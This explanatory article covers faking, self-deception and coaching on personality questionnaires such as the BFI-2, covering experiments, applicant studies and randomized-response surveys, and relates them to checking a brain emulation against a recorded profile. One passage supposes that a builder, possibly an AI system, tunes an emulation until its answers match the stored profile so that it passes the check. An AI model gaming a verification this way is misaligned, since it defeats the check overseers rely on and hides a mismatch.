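# Faking and coaching on personality questionnaires, and what they mean for checking a brain emulation against a recorded profile

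## Personality questionnaires and their proposed use in checking a brain emulation

In a personality questionnaire, people rate statements about themselves on a scale, and a rule converts the ratings into scores on a handful of traits. Psychologists use these questionnaires in research, and employers use them to choose among job applicants. Both uses depend on people describing themselves honestly, which people with something to gain do not always do. The scorer sees only the answers, so applicants who can guess which answers an employer wants can often give them.

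Some much more speculative proposals would use the same questionnaires to check a brain emulation. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, meant to be detailed enough to think and act as that person. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The check would compare the emulation's questionnaire answers with answers the original person gave beforehand. The strength of a match as evidence would depend on how these questionnaires work and how easily someone can steer the result.

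### From answers to a profile

Many questionnaires score the Big Five, broad traits that summarize much of how people differ. They are openness (curiosity, imagination, interest in the arts), conscientiousness (order, diligence, reliability), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness, energy), agreeableness (compassion, respect, trust) and neuroticism (anxiety, low mood, volatile emotions). Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism.

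One widely used example is the BFI-2, introduced in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017). It has 60 short statements, 12 for each trait. Each statement completes the phrase "I am someone who", and the test taker rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half the statements for each trait describe its low end. The scorer reverses the answers to these by subtracting them from 6, so strong disagreement with being lazy counts as a 5 for conscientiousness.

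Some statements are reversed because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose someone answers 4 to all 12 conscientiousness statements. The six reversed answers are scored as 2 and the other six stay at 4, so the average is 3, the middle of the scale. Without reversal, the average would be 4, and the person would appear fairly conscientious.

Here is the conscientiousness scale for an invented test taker, with the statements shortened.

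| Item | Statement | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Disorganized (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | Lazy (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| 13 | Dependable | 5 | 5 |
| 18 | Systematic | 4 | 4 |
| 23 | Slow to start tasks (reversed) | 3 | 3 |
| 28 | Somewhat careless (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| 33 | Neat and tidy | 3 | 3 |
| 38 | Efficient | 4 | 4 |
| 43 | Reliable | 5 | 5 |
| 48 | Leaves a mess (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
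| 53 | Persistent | 4 | 4 |
| 58 | Sometimes irresponsible (reversed) | 1 | 5 |

The scores add up to 49, and 49 divided by 12 gives a trait score of 4.08. Most people describe themselves as more conscientious than not, so this score has to be compared with norms, the scores of a reference group. In Soto and John's sample of 1,000 adults who took the test online, the mean for conscientiousness was 3.43 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, was 0.77. The invented test taker is (4.08 − 3.43) / 0.77 = 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If scores are normally distributed, about 80 percent of the group score lower, which puts this person at the 80th percentile.

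The percentile depends on the reference group. The same score of 4.08 is at about the 84th percentile among only the men in that sample and about the 77th among only the women. The sample also consisted of visitors to a personality website, with an average age under 29, so it only loosely represents the general public. Anyone comparing two profiles should compare the trait scores or make sure that both percentiles use the same norms.

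Scoring the other four traits the same way completes the profile. The BFI-2 also gives 15 narrower scores, three for each trait, with each score based on four statements. Conscientiousness, for example, is divided into organization, productiveness and responsibility.

Reverse scoring protects against thoughtless agreement but not against a test taker who reads the statements. Someone who wants to look conscientious can answer 5 to the six favourable statements and 1 to the six unfavourable ones, for a perfect score of 5.0, at about the 98th percentile. This takes no special knowledge, though Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* offers the form and the scoring key for download.

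### How far honest answers repeat

Even people who answer honestly change some of their answers when they retake a questionnaire. Their mood may be different, they may read a statement differently, or they may waver between "agree a little" and "agree strongly". Psychologists measure the consistency of scores with a retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's scores the first and second time they take the test. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to the others, and a correlation of 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second.

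Soto and John had 110 students retake the BFI-2 after about eight weeks. The two sets of scores correlated at .83 for conscientiousness and .80 on average across the five traits. The narrower four-statement scores were less steady, averaging .73.

These are good figures for a questionnaire, but individual scores can still change a good deal between tests. If the scores have the same standard deviation on both occasions, the standard deviation of the change is √(2(1 − r)) times as large, where r is the retest correlation. For r = .83 that comes to 0.58 standard deviations, or 0.37 of a point on the students' conscientiousness scale. Roughly a third of honest students would shift by more than that in either direction, the equivalent of moving four or five of the 12 answers by one step. Some of this may be real change, since eight weeks is long enough for a student to fall behind or catch up,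 but the correlation can't be used to separate real change from noise.

The retest correlation is also unaffected by a change in score that is the same for everyone. If every student had scored exactly half a point higher the second time, the correlation would have been 1. A high retest correlation shows that people keep their positions relative to one another, but they could all have flattered themselves by the same amount both times.

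Other people's ratings give some idea of how much of a profile is self-image. Soto and John asked friends, partners and other acquaintances of 184 students to rate the students on the same statements the students had used to rate themselves. For conscientiousness, the two sets of scores correlated .53. Acquaintances agree with a good part of what people report about themselves, and where they disagree, neither side is necessarily lying.

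### Faking, self-deception and coaching

Faking good means deliberately answering a questionnaire to look better than one would by answering honestly. Impression management is conscious self-presentation to others, and faking good is the form it takes on a questionnaire. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024) treats the two terms as equivalent, as does much of the literature.

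Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2023), in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, use a wider definition. They define faking as answering in a way that serves a personal goal, prompted by the situation and the person's character together. This includes faking low scores, for example to seem ill. It would also include aiming at one particular profile, flattering or not, which is the kind of faking closest to what the builder of an emulation might attempt.

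People can give flattering answers without faking them. Suppose two people who leave a mess wherever they go fill in identical answer sheets, both strongly disagreeing with the statement about leaving a mess. One knows the answer is false but wants a job, and so is managing an impression. The other believes the answer and shows self-deceptive enhancement, which is a flattering but sincere view of oneself.

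The distinction goes back to *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (Paulhus, 1984). Socially desirable responding means answering in ways that make one look good, and by then psychologists had several scales meant to measure it. Paulhus used factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, on the common scales and found two main factors. He interpreted them as self-deception and impression management.

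Paulhus then compared people's scores under anonymous and public conditions. The scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most when the answers were public. This would be expected if impression management depends on an audience and self-deception is present with or without one. He recommended that researchers control for impression management in personality self-reports but not for self-deception. Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* describes later versions of the scheme, which also divide each component by content. A person can exaggerate agentic qualities, such as competence and drive, or communal ones, such as kindness and cooperation.

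Traits and faking are hard to separate because ordinary trait statements describe and evaluate a person at the same time. People who call themselves reliable are both reporting a trait and praising themselves. Seitz and colleagues note that on most personality items the higher answers are also the more desirable ones, so a high score can come from the trait, from faking, or from both. On some items, though, moderate agreement looks better than the most extreme answer.

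Those exceptions are one reason a test taker might want advice. Coaching means giving test takers advice on which answers score well, how faking is detected, or both. For example, a coach might explain that an employer is looking for conscientiousness and point out which statements measure it, or warn that claiming to be perfect can reveal faking. Coaching can help people fake, but it is distinct from faking because a coached test taker can still answer honestly.

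Researchers disagree about how much faking matters when the stakes are high (when candidates expect to benefit from a good result). Fahey (2017), in *The Construct Validity of the NEO PI-R Personality Inventory in High Stakes*, identifies three camps. One regards faking as a serious problem. Another holds that even if faking occurs, it leaves criterion validity intact, meaning that scores still predict outcomes such as job performance. A third denies that faking is an issue in real selection. The camps are partly addressing different questions, since a test can predict job performance across a thousand applicants and still give a badly wrong picture of one of them. Prediction across applicants may be enough for an employer filling many posts, but checking an emulation requires an accurate picture of one person.

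### The size of a faked difference

Different questionnaires use different scales, so studies of faking usually report a standardized difference, written d. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

d = (mean of the faking group − mean of the honest group) / standard deviation

At d = 0.45, the average faker scores 0.45 standard deviations above the honest mean, which is at about the 67th percentile of honest scores if those scores are normally distributed. On the BFI-2 conscientiousness scale, the standard deviation in the online sample is 0.77, so the difference is 0.45 × 0.77 = 0.35 of a point. Raising about four of the 12 answers by one step would produce that difference. For comparison, women in the online sample scored higher than men on conscientiousness by d = 0.20.

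A d of 0.45 is easy to see between two large groups but nearly useless for judging an individual. On the figures above, when people answer honestly both times, the change in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.58 times the scale's own, so a rise of 0.45 standard deviations is common without any faking.

An average also doesn't show how the increase in scores is distributed across a group. The group's d would be 0.45 if everyone raised their score by 0.45 standard deviations, or if two thirds answered honestly and one third raised their scores by 1.35, enough to move an average person to about the 91st percentile. The group's ranking stays the same in the first case, unless some people reach the top of the scale, but in the second, fakers move ahead of honest people who have more of the trait. Seitz and colleagues report that test takers differ in how much they fake, so the second case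 is closer to the truth.

### Comparing an emulation with a recorded profile

Before the scan, the person would complete a questionnaire such as the BFI-2, and someone would store the 60 answers and the trait scores as the recorded profile. Once the emulation was running, it would answer the same 60 statements. The tester would score both sets of answers with the same key and compare the two profiles, allowing for ordinary inconsistency. A gap of 0.3 on conscientiousness, for example, would be no evidence against the emulation, because the original person's score could easily have changed that much on a retest.

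Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with language models instead of emulations in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, had each model complete the BFI-2 as the person who wrote the posts, and compared the trait scores with the person's real ones. All four models, GPT-4 and three small open ones, were old by 2026 standards, and they did not consistently reproduce the individuals' scores.

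When the model Gemma estimated people's openness scores, its average error was 0.49 points with their posts and 0.47 with no information about them. Most people score fairly near the middle of the population, so a generic set of answers will come fairly close to most people's scores. Whatever is being tested, a match on an unremarkable profile is therefore weak evidence about whose profile it is.

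Beyond that, the comparison can go wrong in two ways.

A person who completed the questionnaire for a job application may have distorted their answers to impress the employer. An accurate emulation that answered candidly would then fail to match the record, and one that matched the flattering answers would pass. Self-deception is less of a problem, because an accurate emulation of someone who sincerely overrates his own tidiness should overrate it too. Impression management, by contrast, depends on the audience and the stakes, which will rarely be the same for the emulation as they were for the person.

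The other possibility is that the builder, whether a human team or an AI system, tuned the emulation to the profile. The builder could adjust the emulation until its answers agreed with the stored ones, or produce many versions and keep the one that agreed best. Neither method requires the original person to have answered dishonestly, and either can produce a close match from an emulation that differs from the person in everything the questionnaire doesn't measure.

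## Experiments in which people are told to fake

Psychologists can study faking by asking people to fake. They typically tell participants to imagine applying for a job they badly want and to answer the questionnaire in whatever way will get them hired. They then compare these answers with honest ones. In a within-person design, the same people answer twice, once honestly and once faking. In a between-person design, researchers randomly split participants into two groups and ask only one to fake.

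The honest answers come from people who have nothing at stake and usually answer anonymously. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) concede in *The “g” in Faking* that some of these people may still not answer candidly. Self-deceptive enhancement should affect both the honest and the faked answers, so it should mostly cancel out when the two are compared.

### How far scores rise

Viswesvaran, Ones and several others have pooled the results of many such experiments. Salgado (2005) summarizes this work in *Personality and Social Desirability in Organizational Settings* and gives an average difference between honest and faked scores of d = 0.6 for between-person designs and d = 0.72 for within-person designs. A difference of 0.6 would move someone with an average honest score to about the 73rd percentile, which on the BFI-2 conscientiousness scale would mean raising five or six of the 12 answers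 by one step. A difference of 0.72 would move them to about the 76th percentile, which would mean raising six or seven answers by one step.

These figures are averages over the traits. According to Geiger and colleagues, people who fake on instruction raise all of the Big Five by similar amounts, while real applicants concentrate on conscientiousness and emotional stability. Applicants have a particular employer in mind, so the difference makes sense if participants take the instruction as a request to look good in general.

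There are two likely reasons why the within-person figure is larger. People who answer under both instructions can see that the researcher expects their two sets of answers to differ. If they answered honestly first, they also know which answers they could improve. Participants in a between-person study see only one instruction, so they have no earlier answers to improve on.

The order in which people answer honestly and fake can also matter. In *Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test*, Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel had 203 people take a Big Five questionnaire and a situational judgment test, which describes situations and asks how the test taker would respond. Everyone took both tests twice, once honestly and once faking good. When the situational judgment test asked what they would be most and least likely to do, the faking effect was d = 0.34 for those who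 answered honestly first and 0.15 for those who faked first, perhaps because people who had already worked out the best answers found it hard to forget them.

Some of the gap could also come from how studies calculate the effect size. A within-person study can divide the average change by the standard deviation of the scores or by the standard deviation of the changes. Suppose scores rise by 0.6 of their standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation of the changes instead gives 0.77 if honest and faked scores correlate at .7, and 0.51 if they correlate at .3. Anyone pooling studies has to convert their effect sizes to the same measure first.

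Salgado regards these experiments as tests of maximum performance. Participants have permission to lie and are asked to do it well, whereas job applicants have to decide whether to lie at all and may lose the job if caught. The experiments therefore measure how far people can move their scores on request, which is a poor guide to how far applicants usually move them. In Salgado's review, the score differences between applicants and employees were much smaller than the shifts in these experiments.

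The experiments also do not set an upper limit on faking. Participants usually have to improvise, without a scoring key or a real job to win. Someone with more time, better information or a stronger motive might do better.

### What people do when they fake

A perfect conscientiousness score on the BFI-2 is about two standard deviations above the mean. If the averages above apply to that scale, the typical faker gets only about a third of the way from the mean to a perfect score.

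*Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales* (Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler, 2025) partly explains why people stop short. It reanalyses two experiments in which students first answered honestly and then faked either high or low scores. Students faking high imagined they had been unemployed for a year and now had the chance of a very attractive job. Those faking low imagined a very unattractive job they did not want to be offered. The questionnaires measured extraversion and, in one experiment, need for cognition, which is roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard.

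Afterwards the researchers asked, "What did you do to fake on the questionnaire?" They analysed 533 written accounts, two each from 186 students and one each from another 161. They sorted the behaviours by the four stages that psychologists commonly distinguish in answering a question:

- comprehension, in which the person works out what the statement means
- retrieval, in which the person recalls relevant information
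- judgment, in which the person compares that information with the statement
- response, in which the person chooses a point on the rating scale.

The accounts suggest that faking often starts before the last stage of answering, where an older view placed all of it. In that view, people work out their honest answer and then edit it. In about 81 percent of the accounts, students described working out what the questionnaire measured and what a high or low score would look like. Most of these students did so using the meaning of particular statements, for example by separating those that indicated extraversion from those that indicated introversion. But the instructions had already named and described the trait, so the figure probably overstates how easily people can tell what an unlabelled questionnaire measures.

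An honest test taker would then recall their own behaviour, but some of the fakers recalled or imagined someone else's. Students mentioned playing a role 77 times, most often that of a person who really had the trait, and sometimes that of an ideal employee or a person faking the test. In 19 accounts, students said they had used their own experiences or characteristics as a guide. In 14, they described aiming for a particular score, and one of these students wanted a medium to low score for need for cognition.

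How much a faked score reflects the real person depends partly on whether they start from their honest answers. Someone who nudges their honest answers upward will usually keep some of their position relative to other people, while someone who answers as an imagined extravert may get much the same score whether they are outgoing or shy.

About 23 percent of the accounts described both agreeing with statements that fitted the desired impression and disagreeing with those that contradicted it. Another 15 percent or so described doing only one of the two. Choosing extreme answers throughout was much rarer, with 43 mentions. Thirty-one accounts described answering the opposite of some reference point, such as the student's own earlier answers.

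The researchers counted even more mentions of avoiding detection, 457, although nobody had warned the students about it. One account could contribute several mentions. Students saved extreme answers for the statements that seemed most important, alternated between "agree" and "strongly agree", or added a few neutral answers to seem authentic. Some tried to stay consistent, answered quickly or watched for control questions. One changed strategy partway through after deciding that always choosing the same answer would look suspicious. Holding back in these ways would keep the average rise well below the maximum.

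Different strategies can also change how widely scores spread. Seitz and colleagues point out that inflated scores tend to pile up at the top of a rating scale, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* accordingly lists a smaller standard deviation among the main effects of faking. In Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler's data, though, the standard deviations grew, which could happen if some students changed their scores a lot and others only a little.

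The behaviours were much the same for both traits, but eight differed in frequency between students faking high and students faking low. These findings rely on what students remembered and chose to write down. Agreement between coders was good on average but lower for some behaviours than for others.

### Aiming at a particular profile

Someone faking a single score only needs to know whether to raise or lower it. Imitating a whole profile is harder, because some traits should be high, others moderate and perhaps one or two low. A person can fake a great deal and still miss the target profile, so Geiger and colleagues distinguish the extent of faking, which is how far answers move from the honest ones, from faking ability, which is how close they come to the target.

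To measure ability, the researchers took a target for each job from O\*NET, a United States database of occupations. In O\*NET, people rate how important work styles such as self-control, persistence and leadership are to the job they do. At least 25 people had rated each job in the study. The researchers chose pilot, tour guide, and television or radio announcer because the three call for different patterns. Simply claiming the maximum of everything would earn a poor score.

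Participants faked two questionnaires for each job. One asked directly about 16 work styles. The other used statements from the NEO-PI-R, a long and widely used Big Five questionnaire, for which O\*NET has no ratings. The researchers filled the gap by having 151 people answer both questionnaires honestly, then using the results to predict each NEO-PI-R answer from the matching work style:

ideal answer = a + b × O\*NET rating

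Here a and b are the intercept and slope for that statement. With invented values of a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, a rating of 4.7 would give an ideal answer of 1.5 + 0.6 × 4.7 = 4.32. Participants answered on a 50-point slider, so they could come close to fractional targets.

In the main study, 210 adults imagined applying for each job as their dream job. The researchers excluded another 89 who failed attention checks, such as a question about which job they were pretending to apply for. They scored the remaining participants in two ways. *Shape* is the correlation between a person's answers and the ideal answers, so it measures whether the person put the high and low points in the right places. *Elevation* is the absolute difference between the person's average answer and the average ideal answer. High shape and low elevation both indicate successful faking.

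The example below uses the O\*NET ratings for four of a pilot's work styles and three invented fakers. The actual tasks had 16 or 32 items.

| Work style | Ideal pilot | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Persistence | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Concern for others | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Innovation | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Average | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
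| Elevation (lower is better) | | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Shape (higher is better) | | .96 | −.67 | none |

To find Anna's shape score, first subtract each profile's average from its four values. The ideal profile becomes 0.6, 0, 0, −0.6, and Anna's becomes 0.6, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5. Multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives 0.36 + 0 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.66. The squared values add up to 0.72 for the ideal profile and 0.66 for Anna's, so

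shape = 0.66 / √(0.72 × 0.66) = .96

Anna rates herself too low on everything but correctly puts self-control at the top and innovation at the bottom. Ben's average is exactly right, but he puts innovation first and so gets the pattern largely backwards. Carl gives the same answer throughout, so there is no correlation to calculate, and the researchers treated the few cases like his as missing.

The real participants' average shape scores were far below Anna's .96. On the work-style questionnaire, the averages were .59 for the pilot, .39 for the tour guide and .14 for the announcer. On the NEO-PI-R statements, they ranged only from .19 to .26. Individual scores varied widely, from −.74 to .88 on the tour-guide version of the work-style questionnaire.

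Much of the difficulty probably came from having to guess the ideal profile. An emulation's builder who had access to the recorded profile would already have the target answers and could copy them.

The shape score has two weaknesses as a measure of skill. Average ratings from people in a job are a reasonable target, but a recruiter might want something else. A person who naturally resembles the ideal pilot could also score well by answering honestly. The researchers collected honest answers but left them out of this analysis because they were interested in how close people came to the target, not how far their answers had moved.

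### Who fakes well

Geiger and colleagues also tested participants' mental abilities. Crystallized intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge, was the best predictor of shape ability, with a standardized coefficient of .50, so people one standard deviation higher in it were expected to be half a standard deviation higher in underlying shape ability. The coefficient was .32 for recognizing emotions in faces and .22 for general mental ability, which the study measured mainly through reasoning with figures. Together the three accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in shape ability.

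General knowledge plausibly helps, since a faker has to know something about what pilots or announcers do. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The shape measure from the six tasks had a reliability of only .33, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the crystallized-intelligence coefficient ran from .04 to 1.19.

None of the three abilities predicted elevation. One explanation the researchers offer is that people understand rating scales differently. Two people might agree that self-control matters more than innovation for a pilot, but one rates them 5 and 4 while the other rates them 4 and 3. They would have the same shape score but different elevations.

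In a follow-up, *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm (2021) asked 134 people to fake answers for three other jobs (security guard, insurance clerk and software developer) and to fake a mental disorder. In one task, participants tried to get a diagnosis of depression from a 37-item health questionnaire without also appearing to have an anxiety, anger or somatization disorder (one involving distressing physical symptoms). They gained points for the right diagnosis and lost points for the others, so exaggerating every symptom was a bad strategy.

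People who were good at one kind of faking tended to be good at the other, although faking illness was also partly distinct, possibly because it was scored differently. General faking ability correlated .54 with general mental ability, this time measured with working-memory tests, and .58 with recognizing emotions in faces. The second correlation fell to .28 once the researchers allowed for the fact that people with better working memory also recognized emotions better.

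Both studies found that more able people came closer to the target. They can't settle which ability matters most, because they used different tests of mental ability and the second didn't measure crystallized intelligence. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* found a related pattern in a real high-stakes assessment: test takers who scored higher on intelligence, mental speed and arithmetic also had somewhat higher estimated faking. However, that estimate measures how much people faked, and someone can inflate their answers a great deal without matching any particular profile.

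## Studies of real job applicants

Real applicants decide for themselves whether to fake, and nobody knows how they would have answered with nothing to gain. Researchers have instead used answers from people who weren't applying, later answers from the applicants themselves, and anonymous admissions of faking. Their estimates range from almost no faking to faking by half of all applicants, and much of the disagreement comes from which of these substitutes they used.

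### Applicants compared with other people

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher by d = 0.45 on conscientiousness and 0.44 on emotional stability, but only by 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.11 means the average applicant would outscore only about 54 percent of non-applicants.

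The pattern also depended on the job. For some jobs, including sales, the traits with the largest differences were not those for jobs in general. Birkeland and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants distort the traits they think the job calls for. That is plausible, but outgoing people may also be more likely to apply for sales jobs.

Comparing applicants with different people who are not applying can understate or overstate faking, because the two groups may differ in their real traits. If the non-applicants are current employees, the employer may have picked them partly for being conscientious. Their honest scores would then be higher than a typical applicant's, and the comparison would hide some of the faking. If conscientious people look for new jobs more actively, the comparison would exaggerate the faking.

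*What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* reduces this problem by leaving out unsuccessful applicants. It compares 546 applicants who were later hired with 365 people already employed, so everyone in the comparison had passed a hiring process. A statistical model estimated each person's level of faking separately from their traits, and the applicants' level was higher by d = 1.00. The two groups did not differ in their general tendency to choose extreme or middle answers. This is a difference in estimated faking, not in trait scores, so the 1.00 can't be compared directly with the 0.45 for conscientiousness. It may also be too high for applicants in general, because an employer who hires high scorers will hire a disproportionate number of fakers.

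Birkeland and colleagues also found substantially larger differences on questionnaires that measure the Big Five directly than on those that measure them indirectly, through scales designed for other traits. The BFI-2 measures them directly, so a profile recorded with it would be more vulnerable to faking.

### The same people tested twice

Testing the same people as applicants and again with less at stake avoids comparing different people. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, pooled 20 studies that did this. People described themselves moderately more favourably as applicants, and their scores were slightly less spread out.

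*Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), an overview by the admission test developer ITB Academic Tests, reports that Hu and Connelly found effects of about d = 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion. The extraversion effect is four times the one Birkeland and colleagues found. The two meta-analyses pooled different studies, and the jobs in them may have called for different traits.

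In *Testing personality in student selection*, participants in a real university admission exam scored higher on all of the Big Five when the result counted than when it didn't. The rise was largest for emotional stability and small for extraversion and agreeableness. One explanation in the paper is that applicants may not want to seem too outgoing or assertive.

Averages like these don't show how many people faked. To estimate this, Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, asked people who had applied for a job to complete the same questionnaire again, this time honestly. Between 30 and 50 percent had scored higher as applicants, depending on how large a difference the researchers required.

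They needed a threshold because honest people's scores change too, with a standard deviation of about 0.58 times the scale's own for conscientiousness on the BFI-2. A strict threshold, based on a 95 percent confidence interval, would count only differences larger than 1.96 × 0.58 = 1.14 standard deviations, equivalent to moving 10 or 11 of the 12 answers by one step. It would wrongly flag only about 2.5 percent of honest people, but it would miss anyone who had faked moderately. A loose threshold of 0.58 standard deviations would catch many more fakers, but it would also wrongly flag about 16 percent of honest people.

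The number of scales matters for the same reason. Donovan, Dwight and Schneider (2014), in *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures*, tested 162 people when they applied for a job selling pharmaceuticals and again after they got it. About half counted as fakers on at least one scale. If each scale wrongly flags 2.5 percent of honest people and the errors are independent, at least one of five scales will flag 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12 percent of them. Chance could therefore account for some of the people counted as fakers, but probably not most.

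Hu and Connelly also found a larger effect in studies that tested people first as applicants and later with low stakes. This is the opposite of the order effect in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. In field studies, though, people tested first as applicants have often been hired by the second test, and this selection alone can make their scores fall.

Suppose an employer hires people who average one standard deviation above the mean on a scale with a retest correlation of .83. Some of them scored high partly by chance and are unlikely to be as lucky next time. Even if all of them answered honestly both times, their average on the second test should be only 0.83 standard deviations above the mean. This drop of 0.17, an example of regression to the mean, would look like faking.

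Another possible reason is that people who have already given an employer candid answers may hesitate to contradict them when they later apply for a promotion.

### Two studies that found little change

Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), in *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, used a much larger sample and concluded instead that faking is not a significant problem in real selection. They studied 5,266 people who applied for a job, were rejected, and applied for it again six months later, taking the same Big Five questionnaire both times. On any given scale, at most 5.2 percent improved their scores, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Only three people changed by more than a 95 percent threshold on all five scales.

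Hogan Assessments, which sells the questionnaire used in the study, goes further and claims that people "can't or don't fake" their answers. It reasons that rejected applicants would try to do better the second time. The experiments with instructed faking show that people can fake, at least on questionnaires in general. The study's data also don't establish that applicants don't fake. Both tests were part of a job application, so people who flattered themselves the first time had the same reason to do so again. If they did it to the same extent, their scores would not change.

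Hogan and colleagues showed that rejection rarely leads people to change how they present themselves. Applicants might not know whether the questionnaire had anything to do with their rejection, and those who had already given what they thought were the best answers would have little reason to change them. A few people's scores did change, and measures of social skill, social desirability and integrity helped predict those changes.

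If a person's recorded profile came from one job application and they got the same scores when applying for a second job, the match would show only that they present themselves consistently to employers.

Ellingson, Sackett and Connelly (2007), in *Personality assessment across selection and development contexts*, did vary the stakes. They searched an assessment firm's database for people who had taken the California Psychological Inventory, a long general-purpose questionnaire, twice. Some had taken it for selection and some for development, where the results help employees improve at their work. The search turned up 713 people:

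| First test | Second test | People |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Development | 77 |
| Development | Selection | 108 |
| Selection | Development | 110 |
| Selection | Selection | 418 |

Researchers can use all four groups to separate the effect of the stakes from changes that would happen anyway. Suppose scores rise by *m* between any two tests, and taking the test for selection adds *f*. People who go from development to selection change by *m* + *f*, and people who go from selection to development change by *m* − *f*. Half the difference between the two changes is *f*. With invented values of 0.10 for *m* and 0.075 for *f*, the changes would be 0.175 and 0.025, and half the difference would be 0.075. The two groups that took the test for the same purpose both times provide a direct estimate of *m*.

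The study's estimate for the effect of selection was about 0.075 standard deviations. On the BFI-2 conscientiousness scale, that would be a change of less than one step on one of the 12 answers.

Ellingson and colleagues' study is better evidence against widespread faking than Hogan and colleagues' study, but several things could have kept its estimate low. Employees who take a test for development may still care what their employer thinks of them, so their answers may not be fully honest. The sample was made up of managers and professionals, who may feel less need to fake. The study also used only one questionnaire, which was not designed to measure the Big Five, and Birkeland and colleagues found smaller differences on such indirect measures. The two tests were taken between 12 days and seven years apart, so some people may have changed in between.

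Griffith and colleagues, by contrast, asked people for honest answers the second time. That request could raise the estimate of faking, because people who know that the researchers want honesty may describe themselves more modestly than they otherwise would. That extra modesty would count as faking in the original application. The most candid answers a person would give without prompting probably lie between these two baselines.

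### Asking people whether they faked

Another approach is to ask people directly whether they faked, but those who lied to an employer may also lie in a survey. The randomized-response method encourages honesty by making it impossible to tell whether any particular answer is a confession.

Suppose 1,000 former applicants are asked whether they exaggerated their good qualities. Each of them rolls a die without showing it to anyone. Those who roll 1 to 4 answer truthfully. Those who roll a 5 say yes whatever the truth is, and those who roll a 6 say no. If 360 people say yes, the calculation is as follows:

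- About 1,000 / 6 = 167 people rolled a 5 and had to say yes.
- The other 360 − 167 = 193 yes answers came from people answering truthfully.
- About 1,000 × 4/6 = 667 people answered truthfully, so the estimated rate is 193 / 667 = 29 percent.

In general, if *π* is the true rate and *λ* is the share of people who say yes, then

λ = (4/6)π + 1/6, so π = (λ − 1/6) / (4/6)

The researcher learns the group's rate but cannot prove that any individual exaggerated, because anyone who says yes can credibly attribute the answer to the die. Answers still carry some information about individuals. In this example, someone who says yes has a 67 percent chance of having exaggerated, compared with about 8 percent for someone who says no.

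The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a direct question that everyone answered truthfully.

The method also depends on people following the rules, and Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, address the criticism that some don't. Someone with something to hide may say no even after rolling a 5. If 290 of the 1,000 people had exaggerated and 60 of those said no whatever they rolled, only about 310 people would say yes. The formula would then give 21.5 percent instead of the true 29 percent.

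The 29 percent in the example matches the average rate that Donovan, Dwight and Hurtz found with this kind of survey in 2003, as Fell and König (2016) report in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* cites a similar survey in which 32 percent of applicants in the United States had exaggerated their positive features. König and colleagues found substantially lower rates in Iceland and Switzerland than in the United States and China. They also found that most applicants had done at least one of several kinds of faking, such as playing down faults or claiming to be more agreeable.

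These rates are close to the lower end of the range from Griffith and colleagues, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. The surveys cover job applications in general, including CVs and interviews, while the retests measure changes on one questionnaire. A person could exaggerate in an interview but answer the questionnaire honestly, or believe that a slightly generous answer doesn't count as exaggeration.

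Still, both methods suggest that many applicants fake and many don't, which makes it hard to correct an old applicant profile before comparing an emulation with it. Subtracting the average effect of 0.45 would leave the fakers' scores too high and make the honest applicants' scores too low. The right correction depends on whether that applicant faked, which we can't infer from the averages.

### Mental ability and applicants' scores

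In the experiments, people with more mental ability matched a target profile more closely. It is harder to find out whether ability also helps real applicants, because many field studies measure faking only for whole groups, not for each person.

Schilling, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores*, used the correlation between people's mental ability and their personality scores, which almost every study reports. Earlier meta-analyses had found little or no correlation among people who were not competing for a place. If more able people are better at working out which answers an employer wants, the correlation should be higher among those who are competing.

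The meta-analysis covered 66 studies with 46,265 participants, including real applicants and people in simulated selection. As predicted, ability was related to personality scores in selection but not outside it. The strength of this relationship varied with the setting, the format of the questionnaire and the kind of ability test. The researchers had expected a stronger relationship in the laboratory, because instructions to fake give everyone a similar motive, so differences in scores should depend more on ability.

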